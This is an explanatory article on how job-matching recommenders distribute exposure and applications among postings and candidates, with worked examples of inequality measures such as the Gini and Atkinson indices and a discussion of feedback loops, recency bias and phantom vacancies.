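# How Job-Matching Systems Distribute Applications, and When the Result Is Unfair

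## What does a job-matching system distribute, and who can be treated unfairly?

A job-matching system is software that connects people looking for work with employers. Commercial job boards such as LinkedIn and Indeed run these systems, as do public employment services (government agencies that help unemployed people find work) and gig platforms such as Freelancer.com, where clients advertise projects and freelancers bid for them. A *posting* is one advertised job, usually for one or a few positions. A *candidate* is a person looking for work on the platform, whether or not they apply. A sizable platform carries far more postings than a candidate could read, so its software selects and ranks some of them, and sometimes notifies the candidate about a posting before they search.

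The platform distributes *exposure*, which is how often a posting appears in front of candidates, while employers decide whom to hire. Applications depend on exposure, because hardly anyone applies for a job they have not come across, and hires depend on applications.

### From posting to hire

A café that needs one barista might advertise on Jobs on Facebook, a free job board that opened in the United States in 2016 and worldwide in 2018, mainly for jobs that don't require a college education. In *Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search*, Bhole, Fradkin and Horton (2021) tracked postings there during 2019. (The journal version is Fradkin, Bhole and Horton (2026), *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search*.) The café's posting stays up for 30 days, and the café can renew it. The average posting in their data lasted 42 days, a slight overestimate because Facebook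 took some postings down early.

Facebook's software then shows people the posting. Some see it in their News Feed, where an algorithm chooses who sees job content. Others get a notification, or open the jobs tab and filter by location and type of work. They first see a small tile with the job title, the employer's name, the posting's age in days and, if the café gave one, the wage. Bhole and colleagues counted a view whenever a tile appeared on a candidate's screen, and a detailed view whenever the candidate tapped it to read the full description. Candidates can apply using a button next to the description, and Facebook fills in much of the form from their profile.

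The café owner can read the applications or ignore them. In one of the study's samples, employers opened 57% of applications and contacted applicants about 38%. Records of what happened next are less complete, because an owner who likes an application may phone the applicant directly. Employers recorded an interview on the platform for only 1.3% of applications.

Applying early seems to help. Bhole and colleagues compared applications to the same posting, controlling for the posting's age when each arrived. Employers opened and answered later applications less often, and the interview rate dropped by more than 65%. The researchers point out that stronger candidates may also apply faster, so this is not a clean estimate of how much applying earlier would help any given person.

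Gig platforms have the same bottleneck. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study of Freelancer.com before and after language models made applications easy to write, estimates that clients seriously considered about 12 applications per posting before and about 17 after. Total applications grew faster, so the share that clients considered fell by about 14 percentage points. The estimate is based on clicks, rankings and timestamps, and on the assumption that clients look first at early and highly ranked applications. On some platforms, software also sorts the applications before the employer sees them, as Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*.

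Once the café hires someone, the job is gone for everyone else, even if the posting is still up. Economists call these leftover postings phantom vacancies. Employers also post some jobs they have little intention of filling. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, cites an estimate from Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, that employers are not actively trying to fill 18–22% of postings in a typical quarter.

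### How a recommender scores a pair

A score largely determined whether a candidate ever saw the café's tile. A *recommender* is a system that scores each pairing of a candidate with a posting, ranks the postings for each candidate, and shows the highest-ranked ones. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the French public employment service, points out that all job recommenders work this way. They differ in the data they use and in what their builders want the score to predict.

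The plainest version is a weighted checklist. It compares what the candidate asked for with what the posting offers, criterion by criterion. Each criterion *k* gets a mark *c* between 0 and 1, and the score is the weighted sum:

U = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K

The French weights are 0.332 each for occupation and skills, 0.1 for distance, 0.066 for pay and 0.003 for type of contract. So a barista job that pays less than the candidate's stated minimum but otherwise fits can still score about 0.93. A better-paid job in the wrong occupation loses about a third of the possible score.

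Bied and colleagues trained their other recommender on past hires. For each person who had found work, the training data contain the posting that person got, *j\**, and other postings *j* that they did not get. Training adjusts the scores to shrink a penalty, added up over all these comparisons:

max(0, S(j) − S(j\*) + η)

The penalty reaches zero once the job the person really got outscores the alternative by a margin η.

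These two recommenders suggest almost entirely different jobs to the same person. On average, the top posting for hiring prospects ranked 2,027th on the candidate's stated criteria, and the top posting on stated criteria ranked 4,403rd for hiring prospects. An application's median chance of success was 6% for postings picked on hiring prospects and 2% for those picked on stated criteria.

Commercial boards mostly train on what candidates do on the site. In *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) at LinkedIn count an application as a positive example and anything short of one as a negative. They reason that people weigh their qualifications and career before applying, whereas a click may show only passing interest. The drawback is that applications are 16 times rarer than skips or clicks. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk,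 Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's newer job search. A fast first stage retrieves postings close in meaning to what the person typed, and a small language model re-ranks the best 250. LinkedIn's engineers train this model to predict relevance as well as five signals, none of which is a hire: clicks, applications, shortlistings, dismissals and a "bad fit" label. In the weights tuned for job search, clicks and applications count for 0.4 each, dismissals for 0.1 and the other two for 0.05 each.

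Bied and colleagues argue that it matters what a recommender is trained to predict. A candidate either applies or doesn't, depending on whether the job looks worth the trouble. In their model, the value of showing someone a posting is the chance that the person applies, times the chance that an application leads to a hire, times the average gain from the job when the person applies. Suppose a candidate is equally inclined to apply for two jobs, but has a 6% chance of success with one and a 2% chance with the other. A recommender trained on applications ranks the jobs equally, although in the model showing the first is worth three times as much to the candidate.

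Each of these scores is calculated for one candidate at a time, so the 6% doesn't reflect what happens if the recommender puts the same posting at the top of a thousand lists. Bied and colleagues acknowledge this and deliberately leave competition between candidates out of their model.

### Why a job is not like a film

A streaming service can recommend one film to a million people because all of them can watch it, but a café that needs one barista will hire only one applicant. Mashayekhi, Li and colleagues (2022) call this property "one worker, one job" in *A challenge-based survey of e-recruitment recommendation systems*, which covers 123 papers. They list it first among the ways that recommending jobs differs from recommending films or products. A job recommendation also succeeds only if the employer agrees, and the job a person would like may not be one they are suited to. Less data is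 available, too, because candidates and postings both leave the system soon after a successful match.

*ReCon* (Mashayekhi, Lijffijt and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example with four candidates and four jobs, A to D. A and B are the two highest-scoring jobs for every candidate. If everyone applies to their top two, A and B receive four applications each while C and D receive none. With one position per job, at most two candidates are hired, and C and D go unfilled. If every candidate could do any of the jobs, recommending a different job to each would have employed all four.

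What happened to A and B is *concentration*, the gathering of exposure or applications on a few postings. *Congestion* is the harmful case, in which the platform directs more candidates to a posting than the employer can use, lowering each candidate's chance of getting the job. Concentration can occur without congestion. Bhole and colleagues contrast a local coffee shop that wants one barista with Amazon, which recruits delivery drivers by the dozen and could handle a number of applicants that would overwhelm the coffee shop.

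### Who loses

Jobs C and D are *orphan postings*, which receive few or no applications or recommendations, with the cutoff set by each study. Their employers may go without staff. Some postings on Jobs on Facebook drew fewer than five applications in their first month, while others published in the same week and commuting area drew more than a hundred. Poor pay or bad hours probably explain part of the gap, and nobody is obliged to send applicants to a bad job. An employer has a stronger complaint when its café offers much the same work as another and the software shows the other café far more often.

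Candidates in a crowd put in more effort, and each application has a lower chance of success. Recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby that Walker reports. LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, says that candidates are sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic, as Burleigh reported in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (2026). The two figures measure different things and should not be added together. Ashby's figures imply that the average application's chance of success has fallen from about one in a hundred to about one in three hundred. If every candidate responded by sending three times as many applications, their chances of getting a job could stay the same, but they would all do more work and employers would read a smaller share of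 the applications.

A job-matching system can also be unfair to a candidate who never sees a suitable job. In the French data, when the list follows stated wishes, the average candidate's best hiring prospect is at position 2,027, and hardly anyone scrolls that far. This candidate gets no rejection to point to and may reasonably conclude from the jobs on the screen that there was no work for them.

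### Two kinds of unfairness

All of these people can lose out without anyone discriminating against them, so it helps to distinguish two complaints. *Unevenness* means that exposure, applications or chances are concentrated on some postings or individuals, whoever they are. *Unequal treatment of groups* occurs when, for example, women and men with similar qualifications see different jobs. Researchers measure unevenness with inequality indices like those economists apply to incomes, and unequal treatment by comparing results between groups.

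Discrimination against job seekers and unequal exposure for employers can each occur without the other. Suppose fifty women and fifty men are looking for work, and a hundred employers have one posting each. A recommender that shows everyone the same ten postings treats women and men identically but leaves ninety employers with no candidates. A recommender that shows each posting to exactly one person, with the fifty best-paid going to the men, gives every employer equal exposure but clearly discriminates against women.

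*Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* (Kumar, Grosz and colleagues, 2023) collects computer scientists' formal definitions of group fairness. For a job recommender, *demographic parity* requires some property of the recommended list to be independent of group. For example, the average salary of the jobs shown should have the same distribution for women, men and non-binary candidates. *Equal opportunity* requires qualified people in each group to have the same chance of selection. *Individual fairness* instead requires two candidates who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, to rank close together.

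Even that last definition depends on a sensitive attribute, so it doesn't help a café that loses out to an identical café down the road for no particular reason. Kumar and colleagues note that studies in this literature always define fairness from the candidate's side, and only six of the 22 studies they tabulate deal purely with recommending jobs to candidates. He, Deng and colleagues (2025) add in *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* that most work on fair hiring algorithms aims at fairness between groups, and much less aims at fairness between individuals. A workable test for unevenness is individual fairness without the sensitive attribute. Postings that are alike in what matters to candidates, or candidates who are alike in what matters for the job, should have similar chances.

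### What the parties themselves call fair

For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people connected with Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal, about fairness: nine candidates, five companies, ten recruiters and sixteen other staff. Unlike the recommenders described so far, this one suggests CVs to a recruiter, who then contacts people and encourages them to apply. The questions about fairness apply reasonably well to both kinds of system, though the answers come from one agency in one country, and only two of the nine candidates were women.

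Most people began by saying that if you can do the job, your age, gender or origin should not count. Their other views differed, and some conflict. A recruitment manager, a candidate and a charity's HR partner all wanted jobs shown to as many candidates as possible. A recruitment consultant thought fairness also meant "not wasting candidates time" with suggestions that would never lead to an interview. It is hard to do both for a job with one position, since showing it to more candidates means more people apply in vain.

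Three candidates cared about getting a proper rejection with reasons, which no ranking supplies. Complaints on Reddit's r/jobs forum also go well beyond group discrimination. A study by He and colleagues, which started from 216,441 posts written between 2019 and 2023, found that candidates also objected to how recruiters read their qualifications, to bias in their dealings with employers, and to the imbalance of power between the two sides.

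Two sales managers at Jobindex said that a small firm should be able to reach the same qualified candidates as a large one. One of them suspected that recruiters unconsciously try harder for big brands. Kaya and Bogers accordingly define fairness to employers as giving similar jobs at different companies the same probability of getting qualified candidates, whatever the company's size or popularity. They define fairness to candidates as giving everyone qualified for a job the same probability of being shown to recruiters, being contacted or applying. They add that the harms to employers and candidates may differ, since losing a job to discrimination harms a candidate severely.

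People mostly talked about individuals when asked what fairness meant, but when asked how they would check a list of 20 recommended candidates, they started counting how many came from each group. One recruiter said that 18 women on a list drawn from an evenly split pool would be a problem. A candidate gave the example of nursing, where a list split evenly between men and women would over-represent men relative to the pool. Only one of the forty people fully supported equal quotas.

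An HR manager at the agency came closest to describing unevenness among individuals. The manager starts at the top of the list and stops after finding thirty qualified people. Page two might have just as many qualified people, "but they won't get the offer because they're not in the top".

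## How is an uneven distribution of applications measured?

On the Danish HR manager's list, all the offers go to page one. Most job platforms fall somewhere between that and an even split. To compare two recommenders, or this year with last year, a platform needs a number for how uneven its distribution is. Most of the measures are economists' indices of income inequality, with postings in place of people and applications in place of money.

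For example, a small job board might have ten postings that received 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 20, 60 and 100 applications. The total is 200, a mean of 20 per posting. Here n is the number of postings, xⱼ is the number of applications to posting j, and μ is the mean.

### Top shares and orphan shares

The easiest measure to explain is the *top share*. The two busiest postings have 160 of the 200 applications, so the top fifth of postings has 80%. *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2022) compares a range of inequality measures on the attention that more than 100 million Twitter authors received for posts they wrote in August 2021. It rates the top share best overall, partly because people already talk about income that way. Ratios did badly. The ratio of the top fifth to the bottom fifth can't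 be calculated when the bottom fifth gets nothing, which was the case for every kind of engagement except views and is also the case on the job board.

The top share stays the same however the other eight postings divide up the remaining 40 applications, so it is not much use to an employer at the bottom. The *orphan share* covers that end. It is the fraction of postings with fewer than p applications, for some threshold p:

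O = (number of postings with xⱼ < p) / n

Of the ten postings, 20% are orphans with a threshold of one, 60% with a threshold of five, and 70% with a threshold of 20, so an orphan share means little without its threshold. Nathan, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *JoLA*, count recommendations instead of applications and point out that a threshold can be too high for any system to meet. One of their datasets has 3,876 candidates and 4,337 postings. If each candidate gets ten recommendations, the average posting gets 8.9, so no system could give every posting nine. They set the threshold at eight.

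### The Gini coefficient and entropy

The *Gini coefficient* uses the whole distribution. Sort the postings from fewest applications to most, so that j is a posting's place in the order. Then

G = Σ (2j − n − 1) xⱼ / (n Σ xⱼ)

The posting with the fewest applications gets a weight of −9, the next −7, and so on up to +9 for the one with the most. The weighted sum of applications is 1,440, and dividing it by 10 postings × 200 applications gives 0.72. A more intuitive calculation gives the same result. If two postings are picked at random, and the same one can be picked twice, the average gap between them is 28.8 applications. Dividing that by twice the mean of 20 applications per posting gives 0.72.

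A Gini of 0 means that every posting has the same number of applications. The maximum is supposed to be 1, but ten postings can't reach it. If all 200 applications went to one posting, the Gini would be 0.9. A Gini of 0 can be out of reach too. With four applications and ten postings, the most even split leaves six postings empty and gives a Gini of 0.6. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, found this kind of problem in all the measures they examined. For the Gini and several others, they propose rescaling the result so that 0 and 1 stand for the best and worst outcomes possible. The job board's 0.72 then becomes 0.80. Without such a correction, a board where applications are scarce will look more unequal than a busy one even if it spreads them as evenly as possible.

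*Entropy* comes from information theory and runs the other way, with high values for even distributions. Let pⱼ be posting j's share of all applications. Dividing by the largest possible value, log n, puts the result between 0 and 1:

E = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log n

The job board scores 0.57. An even split among 3.7 postings would have the same entropy, so in this sense the board works as though it had fewer than four postings. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the usual convention is to let the two empty postings contribute nothing to the sum.

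Entropy is not very sensitive once a distribution is fairly flat. If five postings had 10 applications each and the other five had 30, E would be 0.94, which sounds nearly perfect even though half the postings received three times as many applications as the rest. When Nathan and colleagues compared several recommenders on their smaller dataset, normalised entropy ranged only from 0.92 to 0.99, while the share of postings that were not orphans ranged from 35% to 72%.

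### The Atkinson index

The economist Anthony Atkinson thought that a measure of inequality should state its value judgements openly. As *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains, Atkinson's 1970 paper imagines an independent judge with explicit views about inequality, and compares the mean income with a second, lower income. This second figure is the income that, if everyone had it, the judge would consider just as good as the real distribution. The *Atkinson index* is the proportional gap between the two:

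A = 1 − [ (1/n) Σ xⱼ^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε)) / μ

The parameter ε (epsilon) represents how much the judge dislikes inequality. When ε is 0, the judge cares only about the total, and the index is 0 for any distribution. As ε rises, the postings with the fewest applications count for more.

At ε = 0.5, the index is calculated from the square root of each posting's application count. These roots average about 3.15, and squaring their average gives 9.94. The mean is 20 applications per posting, so the index is 1 − 9.94/20, or 0.50. At this ε, the board's 200 applications are worth about as much as 99 spread evenly across the same postings.

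The index depends heavily on the choice of ε. The same ten postings score 0.25 at ε = 0.25, 0.76 at 0.75 and 0.95 at 0.9. At exactly 1 the formula above would involve dividing by zero, so the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of all ten values) replaces the term in brackets and its exponent. Two of the values are zero, so the geometric mean is zero and the index is 1, its maximum. A single empty posting among a million would also make the index 1. Raising ε further leaves it at 1, because for a fixed distribution the index never falls as ε rises, as *The Census and the Second Law* (2017) points out.

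At ε = 1, the Atkinson index is 1 both for a job board where a single posting gets no applications and for a board where one employer gets all of them. It can also change sharply when only a few applications move. Moving two applications from the busiest posting to the two empty ones lowers the index from 1 to 0.72, while the Gini falls only from 0.72 to 0.70. Nathan and colleagues report that a very significant fraction of postings at public employment services get no applications, so anyone applying the index to postings has to keep ε below 1. Lazovich and colleagues used 0.5, which separated Twitter's different kinds of engagement well and was numerically stable. According to *Interval estimators for inequality measures using grouped data* (2019), 0.5 is also the default in a standard statistics package, but that is a weak reason to choose it, since ε is supposed to express someone's values.

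### How the measures react to a change

The measures differ most in which changes to the distribution affect them. Suppose the board could redirect 20 of the 100 applications at its busiest posting. It might send all 20 to the second-busiest posting, leaving both with 80, or ten to each of the two empty postings.

| Measure | Original | 20 moved to the runner-up | 20 moved to the empty postings |
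|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Atkinson index (ε = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Entropy ÷ maximum | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Postings with fewer than five applications | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Share of the top two postings | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Average applicant's pool | 71 | 67 | 54 |

Every measure improves when the applications go to the empty postings. Sending them to the runner-up changes the measures little or not at all, which seems right because 160 people are still competing for two jobs.

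The last row needs explaining. The average *posting* has 20 applicants, but the average *applicant* is not in a pool of 20. Half of all the applicants are in the pool of 100 and another 60 are in the pool of 60, while nobody at all is in the two empty pools. Averaging over applicants instead of postings gives

Σ xⱼ² / Σ xⱼ = 14,130 / 200 ≈ 71

The average job on this board receives 20 applications, but the average application goes to a job that receives 71. An employer and a candidate could therefore both describe the board accurately and differ by a factor of three and a half on how crowded it is. Dividing 20 by 71 gives 0.28, which is *Jain's index*, a fairness measure that Rampisela and colleagues trace to research on computer networks.

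Concentration affects applicants' chances unequally. Suppose each posting has one position, every applicant could do the job, and employers pick at random. Eight postings have applicants, so eight people get hired, and the average application has a 4% chance. With an even spread, ten people would get hired and the average chance would be 5%. Concentration reduces the number of hires by two, but its bigger effect is on how the chances are shared. With the current spread, half the applicants have a 1% chance, while the person who applied alone is certain of a job.

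### How LinkedIn put the index into its experiments

Online companies usually test a change with an A/B test, in which they give the change to a random group of users (the treatment group) and compare them with a control group that doesn't get it. The standard comparison is between averages, which can hide differences in how the change affects users. A change that doubles visits to a website might take every user from one visit a day to two, or it might more than quadruple the visits of some users and reduce everyone else's.

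Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, describe how LinkedIn added the Atkinson index to its A/B tests. For each test, the company calculates the index separately for the two groups and takes the difference:

δ = A(treatment) − A(control)

Each xⱼ now belongs to a member instead of a posting, and counts something like visits, page views or applications sent. A positive δ means the change widened the gaps between members. The researchers also worked out the index's sampling variance, so LinkedIn can check whether δ is larger than chance would produce.

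One way to choose ε is to ask decision-makers about a hypothetical tradeoff. Suppose a company expects a million visits a week next year, with half of its users accounting for 95% of them. Its engineers can bring the split to 70/30, but total visits would fall. What is the lowest total the decision-maker would accept? The answer determines ε, because only one value makes the two situations equally good. A lowest total of 900,000 visits gives an ε of about 0.22, and 750,000 gives about 0.5. Someone with an ε of 1 would give up more than half of all visits.

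The method rests on treating the value of an outcome as the total times one minus the index:

value = T × (1 − A)

Saint-Jacques and colleagues read a rise of 0.01 in the index as meaning that a person with this ε would rather lose 1% of visits than launch the feature. That is right when the index is close to zero. But a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers 1 − A from 0.50 to 0.49, which is as bad as losing 2% of visits. On a very unequal platform, their reading therefore understates the harm of inequality implied by the decision-maker's own answers.

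A test that covers only some members can reduce inequality among them while increasing it across the whole site. For example, a site might have three groups of equal size whose members visit once, 8 times and 10 times a week. A test that leaves out the first group and raises the second group's visits from 8 to 10 removes all inequality among the people tested. Across the whole site, the index at ε = 0.5 rises from 0.143 to 0.148 because the least active members are further behind. LinkedIn therefore also estimates a site-wide effect. It scales up the results of the treatment and control groups to everyone the feature is meant for, adds the members outside the test, and compares the two totals.

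Applying a test's result to all candidates assumes that a feature works the same way when everybody has it. That may be close enough to true for visits. But candidates compete for the same jobs, so an advantage that 5% of them have during a test may disappear when the other 95% get the feature too.

Each month LinkedIn picks the experiments with the largest effects on inequality, in either direction, and a core team discusses them with the people who ran them. Many of the effects were unintended. In one case, a promotion for a feature did not harm the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled the promotion. In one experiment that reduced inequality, LinkedIn notified job seekers within minutes of a suitable job being posted.

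Fortune (2020) reported that LinkedIn was testing every change to make sure it would not disadvantage minority groups. The index alone can't ensure this because it doesn't use data on group membership. Saint-Jacques and colleagues present it as a complement to group comparisons, useful for catching gaps that nobody thought to monitor, such as the one between members with strong and weak professional networks. In a study of Twitter, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) go a bit further and recommend inequality measures as a possible proxy for average gaps between groups when a platform has no demographic data. The proxy fails completely for a recommender that shows each posting to one person but gives men the best-paid ones, because exposure is then perfectly equal by every index.

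### Envy and inferiority

Counting applications ignores differences between rivals. A candidate may reasonably care more about who else is applying, and about whether other people are seeing better jobs. *FEIR* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure for each concern. It gives every pairing of a candidate and a job two scores. U is how much the candidate would like the job, and S is how suitable the candidate is for it, also described as the chance of getting it.

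*Envy* is how much better a candidate would like someone else's list than their own. If C is 1 for a job on a candidate's list and 0 otherwise, candidate a's envy of candidate b is the sum over all jobs j of

U(a, j) × [C(b, j) − C(a, j)]

*Inferiority* concerns only the jobs on both lists. For each of those, it counts how far b's suitability exceeds a's, and counts nothing if a is the stronger candidate:

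max(0, S(b, j) − S(a, j))

To score a whole system, Li and colleagues add up everyone's envy, ignoring negative values, and divide by the number of candidates. They do the same for inferiority. Their example has two candidates and three jobs, which we can call X, Y and Z:

| | Job X | Job Y | Job Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1: liking / suitability | 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.4 |
| Candidate 2: liking / suitability | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.7 / 0.8 |

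If the system recommends Z to both candidates, neither envies the other, because their lists are identical. However, candidate 1 has an inferiority of 0.4 and will probably lose to candidate 2. If the system recommends X to candidate 1 and Y to candidate 2, they no longer compete, but candidate 1 has an envy of 0.4. Recommending X to both produces no envy and no inferiority, but neither candidate wants that job.

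A system could score perfectly on both envy and inferiority and still recommend jobs that people are unlikely to get. If it recommends Z to candidate 1 and Y to candidate 2, both see their favourite job, so there is no envy, and the recommendations don't overlap, so there is no inferiority. But candidate 1 has only a 0.4 chance of getting Z. Recommending Y to candidate 1 and Z to candidate 2 creates a little envy (0.3 and 0.1) but raises the expected number of hires from 1.2 to 1.7. The total is still higher, 1.10 compared with 1.00, when each chance is weighted by how much the candidate would like the job.

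Platforms rarely have separate scores for how much a person likes a job and how well they suit it, and Li and colleagues used a single score for both in nearly all of their experiments. This makes envy an odd measure to report for an ordinary recommender. If everyone sees their ten highest-scoring jobs, nobody can prefer another person's list, so envy is always zero and all of the unfairness is counted as inferiority.

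Li and colleagues also argue that the strength of a candidate's rivals matters more than their number. They think a candidate with a suitability of 0.7 is better off facing three rivals at 0.69, 0.74 and 0.80 than one at 0.99. This depends on employers being somewhat unpredictable, because an employer who always hired the highest scorer would reject the candidate in both cases.

### What the numbers leave out

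None of these counts measures match quality. If all the nurses on the job board applied to the café and all the baristas to the hospital, but each posting received the same number of applications as before, the Gini, the Atkinson index, entropy, the orphan share and the average pool would not change. Rampisela and colleagues distinguish between fairness as equal exposure for every item and fairness as exposure that depends on how relevant an item is to users. All the measures in their study use the first definition. More applications are also not always better, and Lazovich and colleagues warn that inequality measures are less useful when it's unclear whether more of something is a benefit.

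The number of positions matters just as much. Suppose the posting with 100 applications is Amazon recruiting 50 drivers, and the one with 60 is a warehouse hiring 30 people. Each has two applicants per position, which makes them among the least crowded on the board. The most crowded is the posting with 20 applicants for one position. Counted per posting, the Gini is still 0.72. If we divide each posting's applications equally among its positions and calculate the Gini over all 88 positions, it drops to 0.17. A platform that doesn't know how many people each employer wants to hire can't tell whether a posting with many applications is crowded or has many positions, and the posting may not list that number.

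Some unevenness is deserved. A badly paid job with awful hours should get fewer applications than a good one, and a Gini of zero would mean that candidates had no say in where they applied. A measure can allow for this by comparing only similar postings, as does the *violation of coverage disparity* described by Rampisela and colleagues. For each pair of similar postings, it takes the difference in exposure as a fraction of the larger exposure and subtracts a tolerance, then averages the results across all such pairs. If two near-identical café jobs appear on 100 and 4 screens, the difference is 0.96, and with a tolerance of 0.2 the violation is 0.76. This is very close to the idea that similar postings should have similar chances. However, the result depends on how the software decides which jobs are alike, and the measure leaves out any posting that the system never recommended, such as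 a café job that appeared on no one's screen.

Another way is to estimate how uneven applications would be without the platform's influence. *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* (2014) showed people news stories in different orders and counted their votes. When the order was random, every story got the same attention on average, so the Gini of the votes reflected only differences in appeal. Votes were far more unequal when the order was fixed, and also when stories were ranked by popularity, because that ranking hardly changed after the first 50 people had voted. A job board could run the same test on a small share of its users and treat the random-order Gini as the baseline. That baseline would still include any advantage an employer gets from having a famous name.

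## Why do a few postings draw most of the applications?

Suppose a platform shows each of 1,000 candidates 10 of its 100 postings. If every candidate gets the same ranking, ten postings get 1,000 views each and the other ninety get none. An even spread of the 10,000 views would give each posting 100. The top ten need not be much better than the rest. If the tenth posting scores 0.80 and the eleventh scores 0.79, the tenth gets 1,000 views and the eleventh gets none.

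Chance alone would not concentrate applications on a few postings. If the platform picked ten postings at random for each candidate, nearly all postings would get between 70 and 130 views.

Personalized lists spread views across postings only to the extent that scores differ between candidates. Suppose the 100 postings fall into five occupations, with 20 postings and 200 candidates in each. If the recommender gives everyone in an occupation the same ranking, the top ten postings in each occupation get 200 views each and the other fifty postings get none.

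Few candidates read far enough down the list to spread applications more evenly. Fradkin and colleagues report that in the 2019 experiments on Jobs on Facebook, the average candidate saw 92 postings, tapped on 2.7 and sent 0.33 applications. A few heavy users pull those averages up. The median candidate saw between 17 and 33 postings, depending on the experiment, and only about one in ten candidates applied for anything.

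### Learning from past clicks

When a recommender trains on candidates' past applications, the data partly reflect its own earlier rankings, because candidates can apply only for postings they have seen. *Recommending Dream Jobs in a Biased Real World* (2019), a talk from LinkedIn, addresses the biases that such data introduce.

For example, two cafés advertise the same barista job, and 4% of the people who see either posting will apply. The platform shows each posting to 50 people. By luck, the first café gets three applications and the second gets one, so their measured rates are 6% and 2%. Chance alone makes the two counts differ about four times in five. A recommender that always picks the posting with the higher measured rate then shows only the first café's posting to the next 1,000 people. About 40 of them apply, which lowers its measured rate to about 4.1%, close to the true rate.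 The second café's measured rate stays at 2% because nobody new sees its posting, so the recommender keeps choosing the first. The first café ends up with about 43 applications and the second with one.

Real recommenders also use job titles, locations, skills and similar information, which gives the second café another way back onto the list. But the same kind of lock-in appeared in the experiment that ranked news stories by votes.

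The evidence for a longer-running loop comes from shopping. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon data to simulate recommenders that retrain periodically on their own users' purchases. In the simulation, individual shoppers bought a wider range of things over time, but shoppers as a group bought a narrower range, and demand became concentrated on a few popular items. This can happen if everyone adds the same bestsellers to their basket.

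It is unclear how well this carries over to jobs. Postings often last only days or weeks, which leaves little time for popularity to build up, and Mashayekhi and colleagues note that platforms often treat a re-advertised job as a new item. Popularity can build up for longer where employers reuse the same advertisement. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Timee, a Japanese platform for single shifts, recommendations accumulated on popular templates that produced few openings.

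### The pull of new postings

Candidates also favour new postings. *Application Flows* (Davis and Samaniego de la Parra, 2024) analyses 125 million applications sent between 2012 and 2017 through Dice.com, an American job board for technical jobs. Most of its results concern postings that employers took down within 30 days, which it treats as one opening each. Of the applications to these postings, 45% went to postings less than 48 hours old and 60% to postings less than 96 hours old. This is partly because old postings are scarce on Dice, where half of these postings came down within a week. But the number of applications per posting also drops after the second day. The average posting drew 2.1 applications on its first day, 2.4 on its second, and about one a day or fewer after that.

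Ashby's *Applications Per Job Report*, which uses the recruiting firm's own figures, shows a smaller drop, with about twice as many applications in the first week as in each later week. At that rate, a posting that stays up for four weeks gets 40% of its applications in the first week.

The software may be responsible for some of this. *Job Recommender Systems* (2021), a review of the field, quotes LinkedIn's engineers as saying that their earlier recommender showed new jobs more often because members like to apply for them. The review adds that members could instead be applying for new jobs because the recommender shows them more often, since postings at the top of a list get more clicks whatever people prefer. In *Correcting for Recency Bias in Job Recommendation*, Chen, Ai and colleagues (2019) explain that a recommender trained on those clicks will then favour new postings even more.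 Their recommendations improved when they corrected for this bias during training, which suggests that the recommender had favoured new postings more than candidates did.

Still, people were already applying quickly to new postings before websites began ranking jobs. *Directed Search with Phantom Vacancies* (Albrecht, Decreuse and Vroman, 2020) cites a 1992 study of Dutch employers by van Ours and Ridder, which found that almost all applications arrived shortly after the employer announced the job.

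Facebook also tested whether candidates themselves prefer new postings. It removed each posting's age from the tile for a random group of candidates, and the ranking software had no data on who was in the group. Bhole and colleagues found that these candidates clicked on 3% fewer postings and sent 1.8% fewer applications. They applied less to new postings and more to those over five days old. So candidates look at a posting's age and prefer new ones, even when the ranking doesn't change.

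Job seekers' preference for new postings does not necessarily concentrate applications, because every posting is new at first. In Facebook's test, hiding the age of postings made applications more concentrated. Applications to postings with fewer than five earlier applicants fell the most, while applications to postings with more than 200 did not change. New postings tend to have few applicants, so people who look for them spread their applications out, and they also benefit from applying early. Employers lose out when their posting goes unnoticed in its first few days, since no later rush makes up for it. On some boards they can pay to list the job again, which resets its age.

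### Phantom postings

Applicants also have reason to prefer new postings because an employer may already have filled an old one. *Matching with Phantoms* (Cheron and Decreuse, 2017) introduced the theory of "phantoms", ads that stay up after the job is filled. Its evidence comes from Craigslist, which deletes job ads after a month. If employers removed ads as soon as they hired someone, there would be fewer three-week-old ads than new ones. Instead, Craigslist had about the same number from each week.

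Albrecht and colleagues extend the theory to candidates who can see how old each posting is. These candidates weigh the risk that a posting is a phantom against the number of rivals, and in the resulting equilibrium an application is worth the same at every age. In a simplified version, all new postings are real, half of the month-old ones are phantoms, and employers choose at random among their applicants. An applicant then has the same 5% chance at a new posting with 20 applicants as at a month-old posting with ten. New postings therefore end up with twice as many applicants, although the jobs are identical and everyone has behaved sensibly.

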